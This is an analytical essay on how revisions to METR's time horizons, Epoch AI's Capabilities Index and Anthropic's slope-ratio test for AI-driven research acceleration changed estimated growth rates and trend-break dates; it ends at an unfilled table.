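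A shallower curve lengthens the horizons of strong models and shortens those of weak ones. If the data fix a strong model's curve at 80% success on one-hour tasks, the curve reaches 50% at 4 hours with a β of 1 and at about 5 hours 40 minutes with a β of 0.8. If the data fix a weak model's curve at 20% success on one-hour tasks, the curve reaches 50% at 15 minutes with a β of 1 and at about 10 minutes 40 seconds with a β of 0.8.

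The penalty therefore made recent models look better than they were and early ones slightly worse, so the correction changed recent horizons most. METR left the penalty in the code but raised C to 100,000, which makes its effect negligible.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was the strongest model in the series when METR found the mistake. Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* gives METR's original estimate of the model's time horizon, about 14.5 hours, with a 95% range from 6 to nearly 98 hours. The correction lowered the estimate by about 17%, to 11 hours 59 minutes. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, gives the corrected range as 5.3 to 66 hours.

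The correction changed the trend only slightly. If the time horizon for GPT-4's first version stays at 3.5 minutes, the doubling time from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 rises from about 133 days to about 138. The true change is probably slightly larger, since GPT-4's time horizon should also have gone up a little.

But people had already used the first figure. *METR's 14h 50% horizon impacts the economy* records some of the reaction. The forecaster Peter Wildeford predicted horizons of 2 to 3.5 working weeks by the end of the year. One commenter thought Opus 4.6 was not that much better than Opus 4.5, so the result was obviously noise from a test that had become too easy.

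According to Planned Obsolescence, the suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the corrected time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 was still twice that of GPT-5.2, a model only two months older. He concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in those months was real or a statistical artefact.

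### Other defensible formulas

After finding one mistake, METR tested how much its results depended on legitimate choices. It focused on Opus 4.6 because that model's time horizon was closest to the upper limit of the task suite and the data constrained its curve least. The table gives some of the results.

| Change to the analysis or the data | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None (the corrected estimate) | 11 h 59 min |
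| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | about 9 h |
| Use one slope β for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjust for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7 h 11 min |
| Leave out public tasks and adjust for errors in length | 5 h 20 min |

For the row on tasks under 15 minutes, METR altered the data to show how much failures on short tasks matter. The altered results are better than Opus 4.6's real ones, yet the horizon is about three hours shorter. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the formula gives such failures almost no probability, so a few of them make the whole curve shallower and move the 50% point to the right. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and shortens the horizon.

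METR tried eleven other curves, including some that assume no particular shape. For Opus 4.6, the results varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. Most of the curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models. METR then removed one group of similar tasks at a time and checked how well each curve predicted the missing results. The version with a single slope for all models did best, so the 8 h 20 min figure is better supported than most of the alternatives.

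About 15% of the tasks are public, so models could have seen them in training. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that cut comes from five of the machine-learning problems in RE-Bench, rated at eight hours each. Opus 4.5 had never succeeded on one of them, and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Opus 4.6 seems especially good at optimisation problems of this kind. If so, its longer horizon is a real result, but it depends heavily on METR having included these five problems.

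Errors in the task lengths also raise the horizons of the strongest models. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest listed times are disproportionately overestimates, for the same reason that record models tend to have lucky scores. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This method is rough, since adding as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

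By this method, errors in task length had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so the adjustment would lower the end of the series and leave earlier estimates nearly unchanged. If Opus 4.6's horizon were 5 h 20 min and GPT-4's remained 3.5 minutes, the doubling time between them would be about 163 days instead of 138. A horizon of 5 h 20 min is still just inside METR's published range for Opus 4.6, but a trend through the central estimates doesn't show that most of the plausible corrections are in the same direction.

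Results at 80% success are less settled. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of the new suite, finds that METR overstates 80% horizons by about a factor of ten because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own Bayesian model gave recent 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had combined tasks with measured human times and tasks with estimated ones, and had therefore treated errors in the estimates as real differences in difficulty. Neither model changes the trend in horizons much.

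### Did the break date move?

Epoch AI found a break in METR's series in October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterwards. The table it published with this result uses values from METR's old task suite, including 137 minutes for GPT-5, 289 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.4 for the first GPT-4. When Epoch changed how it joined the two trend lines, the break in its own index moved by a day, but the break in METR's series did not move.

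*I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, puts the break in March 2024 for 50% horizons and April 2024 for 80% horizons. Its data come from METR's live page, which opened on 6 February 2026, after the new suite came out, so they are almost certainly new-suite values, with old estimates for the earliest models. Korenblit, replying to the Bayesian reanalysis, also put the break in early 2024. In his fit the slope rises from 0.41 to 3.14, far more than Epoch AI's 40% increase. But a single straight line fitted almost as well, and he called the result "a lean, not a clear win".

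So the estimated break is about seven months earlier on the new data. A comparison of four models that appear in both suites may explain why. The table gives the doubling time between each model and the next, calculated from METR's estimates and the release dates in Epoch AI's table.

| Interval | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4 (November 2023) | 362 days | almost no growth |
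| GPT-4 (November 2023) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 175 days | 117 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 115 days | 113 days |

On the old suite, growth in time horizons speeds up in stages and is clearly faster only in 2025, so a fit with a single break places the break late. On the new suite, time horizons barely grow during 2023 and then grow at about the same rate from the end of that year to the end of 2025, so the natural place for a break is around the start of 2024. Most of this difference comes from one revision, which cut the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 by 57%.

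That is weak evidence for a date. The 95% range for that model on the new suite is 1.6 to 7.5 minutes. The two published fits also differ in more than their data, since the later one could include models released after Epoch AI's analysis. METR has published the results for both suites, so an analyst could separate these effects with the staged refit from the first section.

A difference in release dates may also matter. METR could no longer test the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it tested similar models and plotted their scores at the originals' release dates. Epoch AI's table does the same for GPT-3 but dates the GPT-3.5 score to September 2023, when the substitute came out. GPT-4, with a horizon nine times as long, was already out by then. If Epoch AI fitted the table as printed, GPT-3.5 was not a record and dropped out of the fit, leaving only GPT-2 and GPT-3 from the years before GPT-4.

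A sharp break may also be the wrong description. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight curves on new-suite data from 2023 onwards. The best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, and Epoch AI said it could not determine a precise growth rate. The Bayesian reanalysis similarly found that steady exponential growth, two accelerating curves and one that levels off all fitted the new-suite data about equally well, but their forecasts diverge quickly. Steady growth reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, while the quadratic curve reaches it in November 2027.

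METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

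This affects the break date because the frontier crossed that easy stretch during 2024. The frontier horizon was below 4 minutes on the new suite at the end of 2023, and about 30 minutes on the old suite with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the fast growth that suggests a break in early 2024 may therefore come from how the tasks are spread over difficulty. Horizons then grew just as fast through the harder range in 2025, so on Fithian's scale of difficulty the acceleration would probably come later, closer to Epoch AI's original date.

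### Old values and longer tasks

Revised figures don't replace the old ones everywhere. The questions and answers in a 2 September 2026 copy of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still give GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, the old-suite value, seven months after METR had raised it to 3 hours 34 minutes. In the same section, METR justifies fitting an exponential trend with a test on models released up to March 2025, before either revision. For o3, the paper by Kwa and colleagues gives 110 minutes, Epoch AI's table gives 91, and METR's comparison of the two suites gives 94 and 121.

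METR's page has a dated log of changes. The 3 March entry mentions a regularisation mistake that affected the measurements, but doesn't give the size of the effect. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

On 20 November 2026 METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks. In one exercise models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. METR's original estimate of the doubling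 time was about seven months. The article wrongly attributes a four-month doubling time to the original plot, but that figure comes from later data for the recent part of the series.

Longer tasks should make it easier to tell the newest models apart, but they change the mix of tasks again. Unless METR also ran the 2024 and 2025 models on them, a trend that joins the new estimates to the old ones will switch task suites in 2026, and a change of pace that year would be hard to distinguish from an effect of the switch.

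## The Epoch Capabilities Index: every past score re-estimated at each update

METR re-tested 14 of its 33 models and left the other estimates unchanged. Epoch AI cannot update its capabilities index piecemeal, because one calculation produces all the scores together. Each time the staff rerun it, every model's score can change, even if nobody has tested the model for years.

The index draws on 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* explains that a single benchmark tends to stop being useful within one to three years because the best models eventually get nearly everything right. No model has been tested on all 41. The calculation estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from the models tested on several of them, much as an examiner could compare two exams by looking at students who sat both.

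### One curve per benchmark

The index assumes that a model m's score on a benchmark b follows

performance(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its index score. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. σ is the S-shaped curve from METR's formula, but here capability replaces the logarithm of the time horizon. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

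Epoch AI illustrates the slope's effect by comparing WeirdML, which tests whether a model can write machine-learning code for unusual problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

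The formula can also be solved for capability. A score of p on one benchmark implies a capability of D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α, so a model that scores 72% on ARC-AGI should have a capability of about 150. Each benchmark gives a slightly different estimate, and the published score is a compromise between them.

Scores near 0% or 100% are much less informative than scores in the middle. On ARC-AGI, a rise from 50% to 54% corresponds to less than one index point, while a rise from 95% to 99% corresponds to about eight. If a model scored near 100% and had no other results, one mislabelled question could therefore look like several months of progress.

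### Why a score moves when nobody has re-tested the model

The calculation estimates C, D and α together, so each depends on the others. Suppose benchmark A has a difficulty of 140 and an old model scored 50% on it, which puts the model at 140. Epoch AI then adds a new model that other tests place at 150, but it also scores only 50% on A. Either the new model is weaker than it seemed or A is harder. If the best compromise raises A's difficulty to 143, the old model's score rises to about 143 as well. Epoch AI tells users that scores "may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed".

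Epoch AI scored GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, at 161.06 in data from 1 September. By 16 September its score was 162, according to Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a page listing the work of the statistician who leads the index. Even allowing for rounding, the score rose by at least 0.4 points in two weeks. Epoch AI may have added new results for Sol, or the arrival of GPT-6 Astra may have changed the score.

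The scale itself depends on two models. The formula fixes only differences in capability, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and converts every raw estimate:

index = 130 + 20 · (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

Suppose the raw estimates are 1.0 for Sonnet, 2.0 for GPT-5 and 2.2 for a newer model. The newer model scores 154. If better test results raise GPT-5's raw estimate to 2.1, GPT-5 stays at 150 and the newer model drops to 151.8. A weak model with a raw estimate of 0.5 rises from 120 to 120.9. The gap between any two models whose raw estimates did not change shrinks by about 9%.

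A change of this kind lowers every growth rate by the same proportion. It cannot move a break date or alter the ratio of growth before the break to growth after it, because it rescales the whole chart evenly. Epoch AI advises ignoring absolute slopes and comparing slopes with each other. Re-estimation affects the break only when it changes some models' scores relative to others.

The anchors also keep the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at 20 points in every vintage, whatever new evidence emerges about either model. The two models came out 413 days apart, on 20 June 2024 and 7 August 2025, so the rate of increase between them is always 17.7 points a year. Because their scores are fixed, the anchors have no uncertainty ranges, and the range around any other model's score shows uncertainty about its position relative to them.

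Epoch AI notes in its paper on the method that the calculation does not use release dates. Correcting a date therefore moves a model sideways on the chart without changing any score.

### Best scores and a Bayesian fit

Developers now release models with several settings, such as medium or high reasoning effort, and the same model can score very differently depending on the setting. When the index launched, the upper anchor was GPT-5 at medium effort, according to a comment under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. In the December 2025 table it was GPT-5 at high effort. The September 2026 table lists "GPT-5" with no effort level.

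In early 2026, Epoch AI changed which scores the index uses. The index now takes each model's strongest result across its settings, according to Aigazine's *Epoch AI Updates Capability Index with Stronger Benchmarking Method*. Aigazine's range for GPT-4 doesn't match Epoch AI's own tables, but *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a rebuild of the index by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, describes the same rule. Epoch AI takes the best score separately for each benchmark, so a model's entry may combine a medium-effort result on one test with a high-effort result on another.

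Each change in what counted as "GPT-5" moved the 150 mark. If GPT-5 at high effort had scored 151 on the launch scale, resetting that score to 150 would have shrunk every gap between scores by about 5%. Because the change would have been proportional, the date of any trend break would have stayed the same.

However, the best-score rule can move models relative to each other. Test results vary by chance, so the best of several tends to be too high. With independent random errors, the best of four equally good settings averages about one standard deviation too high, an advantage that a model with a single setting does not have. Recent reasoning models have more settings than the models of 2023, so the rule should favour the recent end of the trend. GPT-5, one of the anchors, also has several settings, which cancels part of the effect because every other score depends on its distance from the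 anchors.

On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI announced a larger change, a Bayesian version of the index by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the earlier method chose the parameters that minimized total squared error plus a small penalty on large values. Its uncertainty ranges came from refitting the index to resampled data. The Bayesian version starts from broad assumptions about each parameter and calculates a distribution of plausible values. The published score is the average of that distribution, and the range covers the middle 90%.

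The two methods also treat errors differently. Under squared error, a four-point miss counts the same wherever it occurs. The new version assumes that scores vary less near the ends of the scale, with a standard deviation of

2 · σ_b · √(μ(1 − μ))

where μ is the expected score and σ_b measures how noisy the benchmark is. With σ_b at 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50% and about 2 points at 99%. A miss of four points is then trivial in the middle of the range and serious near the top. The change should matter most for strong models on old, nearly saturated tests and for weak models on hard ones.

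The new version also includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark results fall between 10% and 90%, whereas any four results were enough before. This may exclude some very weak models, though these never set records. Any trend fitted to data downloaded after 4 November uses a different estimator from the one behind every break date Epoch AI had published by then.

### How a corrected test reaches the index

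The index's inputs include results on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. *Interpreting ECI* lists, for example, 8% for GPT-5 nano and 19% for GPT-5 mini on a version dated 28 February 2025. In June 2026 Epoch AI released *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* after an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43.

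A correction like this affects some models more than others. Suppose a tenth of the answers in a test's key are wrong, so that correct answers to those problems count as mistakes. The table shows two models before and after the correction, assuming a slope of 0.1.

| | Score with wrong keys | Corrected score | Rise in capability implied by this test alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 9% | 10% | 1.2 points |
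| Strong model | 81% | 90% | 7.5 points |

Here the strong model gains about six points more than the weak one. If both had gained the same amount, the calculation could have lowered the test's difficulty and left the models' scores unchanged. Instead, part of the difference will make the test's slope steeper, and part will raise the strong model's score. Results on other benchmarks reduce the effect. If the strong model has ten equally informative results, a six-point disagreement on one of them moves its score by about 0.6.

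Fixing unsolvable problems tends to raise the newest models' scores most and steepen the end of the trend. The models of 2023 scored close to zero on FrontierMath with or without the errors. Correcting other kinds of error, such as a loose answer key that let models pass with a lucky guess, could have the opposite effect.

Epoch AI cannot re-test every model, because developers withdraw old ones. It can treat the two versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty and slope, or put old and new results under one name. Separate entries are safer, but they leave fewer models connecting FrontierMath to the other tests. A single entry would mix corrected results for new models with uncorrected ones for old models, as METR's stitched trend does.

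### The break test of December 2025

The two-line fit that put the break on 8 April 2024 used 17 record-setting models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch AI estimates growth of 8.3 points a year before the break (90% range 6 to 11) and 15.5 points a year after it (13 to 18). The range for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one is 1.3 to 3.1, and the range for the break date spans 17 months.

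The evidence for two lines instead of one is moderate. On AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, the two-line model scored 43.6 and the single line 48.8, where lower is better. On the stricter BIC, they scored 47.0 and 50.4. Epoch AI converts these into odds of 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1 in favour of a break. Both measures treat the break date as one ordinary parameter and don't adjust for the search through 5,000 dates, so the true odds are probably lower.

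For this analysis, Epoch AI produced a special vintage of the index. It added models released before 2023, which the regular index leaves out, even those with only three results, and refitted everything. The rankings hardly changed. The largest move was Claude 3 Haiku's drop from 97th to 102nd place.

The early models still matter a great deal to the break, because four of the 17 records come from before 2023. Growth rates calculated from the table fall into three periods. From Gopher, which DeepMind released on 8 December 2021, to GPT-4 in March 2023, the record rose by about 17 points a year, or about 13 if the count starts with Google's GLaM, released five days after Gopher. The record rose by only 2 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4o in May 2024, and by about 17 a year after that.

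The slope of 8.3 before the break is thus an average of a fast 2022 and a nearly flat 2023. The same data also fit a pause after GPT-4 followed by a return to the earlier pace. The early scores are too uncertain to decide between the two descriptions, since Gopher's range is 82 to 110.

Epoch AI says that excluding models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions. Refitting its table without them still shows an acceleration, and a larger one, but does not support the conclusion about its date. GPT-4 becomes the only record before Claude 3 Opus, released on 29 February 2024, so any break between the two fits equally well. A break before February 2024 would imply that the frontier had been getting worse, which leaves February, with growth of at most 1.3 points a year before the break and 16 after it.

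### The same models nine months later

Epoch AI publishes each analysis with its data, which preserves vintages almost by accident. The September 2026 table shows what happened to the scores behind the April 2024 break.

| Model | December 2025 table | September 2026 table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant | 121.5, no release date | 121.1, 9 August 2023 |
| GPT-4 | 125.8 | 126.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.3, 24 May 2024 | May version: 127.2, 14 May 2024; September version: 132.7, 24 September 2024 |
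| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March version | 144.0, 9 April 2025 | 144.6, 31 March 2025 |
| o3-pro | 148.8 | 147.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | not in the table | 155.1 |

Of the twelve December records that appear as single entries in both tables, ten changed by 0.6 points or less. The scores of weak models changed far more, with Meta's LLaMA-7B rising from 91.4 to 96.0 and DeepSeek Coder 1.3B from 51.7 to 62.9. These changes would distort a trend fitted to all models, but not one fitted only to records.

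Small revisions reversed the order at the top. In the December table, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the best model of 2025 and GPT-5.2 never held the record. In the September table, GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro when it came out on 11 December 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro, a late addition, beat both. The uncertainty ranges of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 overlapped widely from the start, so nobody should have been confident about their order.

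Claude Instant turned out to be newer than GPT-4, so filling in its missing date does not add a record.

The change to Gemini 1.5 Pro matters most for the break. The single December entry probably combined results from the September 2024 version with the release date of the May version, which put a score of 132.3 on the chart four months too early. With the two versions listed separately, neither is a record. The May version scored below GPT-4o, which had come out a day earlier, and the September version scored below OpenAI's o1-mini, which was already out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the misdated entry had kept from being a record, now becomes one.

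Epoch AI has not published a new fit of its two-line model to the later data, so the figures below are recalculated from its two tables by ordinary least squares. On the December data, this method reproduces Epoch AI's published slopes and its R² of 0.965.

| Data used for the fit | Break in 2024 | Points a year before | Points a year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 table | 8 April | 8.3 | 15.5 |
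| Same table with only Gemini 1.5 Pro split | about 13 May | 8.2 | 16.3 |
| September 2026 scores and dates for the records up to Gemini 3 Pro | about 3 May | 8.3 | 15.7 |
| The same, plus GPT-5.2 Pro and the four records of 2026 | about 30 April | 8.3 | 15.6 |

The last two rows keep the December scores for the four models from before 2023 because the September table does not include those models. The trend in these rows therefore combines scores from both tables and cannot show how the new method would have treated the early models.

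Correcting the one misdated entry moved the break by five weeks, but the other revisions moved it partly back, so the net change was smaller. Adding GPT-5.2 Pro alone moves the date by less than a day, and adding the four records from 2026 moves it by only a few more days. All the recalculated dates lie well inside Epoch AI's published range of 17 months.

The estimated break also tends to jump from one release date to another. In the December table, the best fit is at the release of GPT-4 Turbo on 9 April, within a day of the published date. With Gemini 1.5 Pro split, it is at the release of GPT-4o on 13 May. The squared error is often lowest exactly at a model's release date, so a small revision can move the estimate to the next model's release. The exact day of the estimated break therefore reflects when companies released models more than when progress changed.

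### A split by type of model

Changing the method moves the date of the break much further. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis fits separate lines to the record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models instead of searching for a break. The reasoning line starts with o1-mini in September 2024 and rises 14 points a year, while the other runs from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and rises 6 points a year.

The two lines do not have to meet. On 12 September 2024, when o1-mini came out, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other line is at about 132.6. The gap of nearly five points equals four months of progress at the new pace, or about nine at the old one. A fit with two connected lines cannot jump, so its steeper climb has to begin earlier to reach the reasoning models' scores. That is probably part of why the connected two-line fit puts the break in spring 2024 and gives a steeper slope afterwards.

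The slower line measures something different from the December fit. It shows how fast models without extended reasoning were improving, including during the year when companies had started putting their effort elsewhere. Five of its ten models came out after o1-mini, and none of them set a record for the index as a whole. The line also leaves out everything before GPT-4, including the fast growth of 2022. Epoch AI simplified the sorting by counting every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, although some, such as GPT-4.1, were not.

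The September line was first tested soon after, when GPT-6 Astra scored 166. The line had predicted a record of about 165.8 for mid-September 2026. The 90% range for a new record on that date was about 162 to 171, so the score is also consistent with a somewhat slower or faster trend.

### Could the tests have caused the break?

Both the index and METR's time horizons began rising faster in 2024. Sceptics argue that the benchmarks changed that year too. As models improved, test designers introduced harder benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Sceptics say these separate similar models more sharply than the older tests did. If so, steady progress could look faster once frontier models moved from the old tests to the new ones.

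METR's suite could have the same fault, because it joins a set of very short software tasks to a set of longer ones. Fithian's finding that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks would have a similar effect. If so, the agreement between the index and the time horizons would only show that both had a seam in about the same place.

The slope α exists to prevent this. A sharper test gets a steeper curve, and the calculation accounts for that when it converts scores into capability. But the adjustment is correct only if every benchmark follows the same S-shape, stretched or shifted. Suppose a model family scores 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% on one test in successive years. With the logistic curve, capability rises by about one unit each year. With the complementary log-log curve, another common choice that leaves 0% slowly and approaches 100% quickly, the yearly gains shrink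 from 0.90 to 0.79, 0.64 and 0.48. The mirror image of that curve gives the same gains in reverse order, so progress appears to accelerate. The scores alone can't always show which curve is right, especially for a benchmark with only a few results in the middle of its range.

The problem is worse because old and new tests share too few models. In the Policy Lab's rebuild, only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a result, and the average test-taker has about six results. Its table is emptier than Epoch AI's because it counts every effort setting separately and includes groups of humans. Still, the eight benchmarks that best represent its category of older question-answering tests were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, and no frontier model has taken them. The models that link the old tests to the new ones therefore come from around the time of the estimated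 break.

In the rebuild, four separate skills also predicted left-out scores far better than one general capability did. If models have several skills, the mix of tests affects which model ranks highest. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering benchmarks. If the index gained mathematics and programming tests in 2024, just as companies began to train models intensively on those subjects, its scores would have risen faster than they would have with a fixed mix of tests.

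WeirdML is the closest thing to a control because it is a single test, not a combination of old and new parts. Epoch AI found no acceleration in it, but did find one in the general index, in METR's horizons and in an index of mathematics tests. The sceptics' explanation predicts this pattern, but the pattern also fits Epoch AI's explanation that WeirdML allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. WeirdML's data also cover only about one year before reasoning models, too little to rule out a break.

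The agreement between the index and METR is weaker evidence than it seems. At the index's launch, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that ratio, 15.5 points a year is a doubling every 118 days, close to the 109 days that METR measured for models since 2024 on its old suite. The two measures will tend to share their errors because they convert into each other so easily and test the same models on overlapping skills.

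An artefact probably does not explain the whole acceleration. A wrongly shaped curve would bend the scale gradually, so it would not easily explain why o1-mini scored well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released less than three months earlier, on the same generation of tests. Sonnet's score is fixed at 130, and o1-mini scored about 136.5 in both tables. Models did make gains of that kind on the tests in use at the time. Whether the gains extend to work that nobody can check automatically is less certain, and Epoch AI warns that its evidence comes mostly from programming and mathematics. The size of the acceleration is the weakest part of the claim, because it depends on comparing models from 2022 and 2023 with later ones across the sparsest part of the data.

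Running the new tests on GPT-4 and the old tests on current models would fill that gap, at least for models that companies still offer. Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics and software engineering cannot fill it, because Epoch AI rescales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Any acceleration in the general index therefore appears in them automatically.

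## Two official readings of acceleration: Anthropic's slope test and the UK AI Security Institute's doubling time

Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, both measure how fast the strongest models are improving and use the result to judge risk. Anthropic looks for signs that AI is speeding up its own development, while the Institute tracks how quickly models are getting better at long computer-security tasks. Both organizations' published figures changed a good deal within a year, and understanding why requires knowing what happened to the data behind them.

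### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when a more capable model requires stronger safeguards. One threshold, explained in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic's published document on the model's tests and risks), concerns AI that does AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically speeds up progress, for example by doubling its pace.

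Anthropic counts only acceleration caused by AI, because it is worried about a feedback loop in which better models build better models. A company can also move faster by hiring people or buying chips, so Anthropic uses the overall pace only as a first filter. If the pace has not risen, staff conclude that AI is not accelerating it, and if it has, they look for the cause. The filter could miss AI's contribution if that contribution offsets a slowdown elsewhere and leaves the overall pace unchanged.

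To measure the pace of AI progress, Anthropic built the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which applies the method of the Epoch Capabilities Index and adds Anthropic's own test results. The scale is based on about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models and benchmarks link the public and internal data, so AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

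Anthropic keeps the highest-scoring setting of each of its models, fits two straight lines to the models that set a record, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means the pace has doubled. Anthropic runs the test three times, each time placing the break between the lines at a different one of the three models before the newest.

### One model, several ratios

For Mythos Preview, the slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on the blog forecastingaifutures, gives the slopes behind the lower figure as 15.5 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.8 after.

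Most of this range comes from arithmetic. In its card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted one line through its eight record models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview lies 5.8 points above it. If the earlier models sat exactly on the line, the ratio would vary with the break as follows.

| Break at | Months until Mythos Preview | Gain the old line predicts | Actual gain | Actual gain per year | Ratio |
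|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | about 4.5 | 5.1 | 10.9 | 29 | 2.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | about 2 | 2.3 | 8.1 | 48 | 3.6 |

A later break spreads the same 5.8-point jump over fewer months. With the break at Opus 4.6, the "new trend" contains one new model, so a faster pace and a single jump would give the same ratio. Opus 4.7, the next model, was only about one point above the old line, as expected after a single jump. It had no effect on the ratio because Mythos Preview had already scored higher. Counting only models that set a new high score is defensible for a question about the frontier, but it discards some of the evidence against a change of pace.

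The score for Mythos Preview is also uncertain, since most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic's error bars come from refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average, samples that each contain 80% of the data vary only about half as much as fresh samples of full size would, so the bars are too narrow unless Anthropic corrected for this. They also leave out what Anthropic calls its greatest uncertainty, the choice of benchmarks. A different reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker.

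Anthropic refitted the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. Few publishers of AI trends attempt this check. Anthropic describes it in one sentence and doesn't give the ratio for each date, so readers can't tell how often the test would have raised a false alarm.

### Why Anthropic did not blame AI

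Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upward, but gave several reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. Interviews with the people involved indicated that they had made the main advances without much help from the models of the time. A bend leading up to Mythos Preview could only reflect help from earlier models. Several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own turned out to describe something smaller when staff followed them up.

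The last reason concerns productivity. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as working without AI. But testing new ideas also takes computing power, and Anthropic estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. If the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, and a 40-fold gain doubles it, then a fourfold gain raises it by about 30%.

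The interviews are the most direct part of this evidence, but Anthropic concedes that they are also the hardest to substantiate publicly because the details are sensitive. It was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### How the figures changed from card to card

Later cards did not repeat the test in the same form. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May 2026) concludes that the model does not advance the frontier. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) ranks that model no higher overall than Claude Fable 5. For the autumn models, thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7 times from the Haiku 5.5 card. The Opus 5.5 figure may not be a ratio of slopes.

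| Card | Published reading | Basis or caveat |
|---|---|---|
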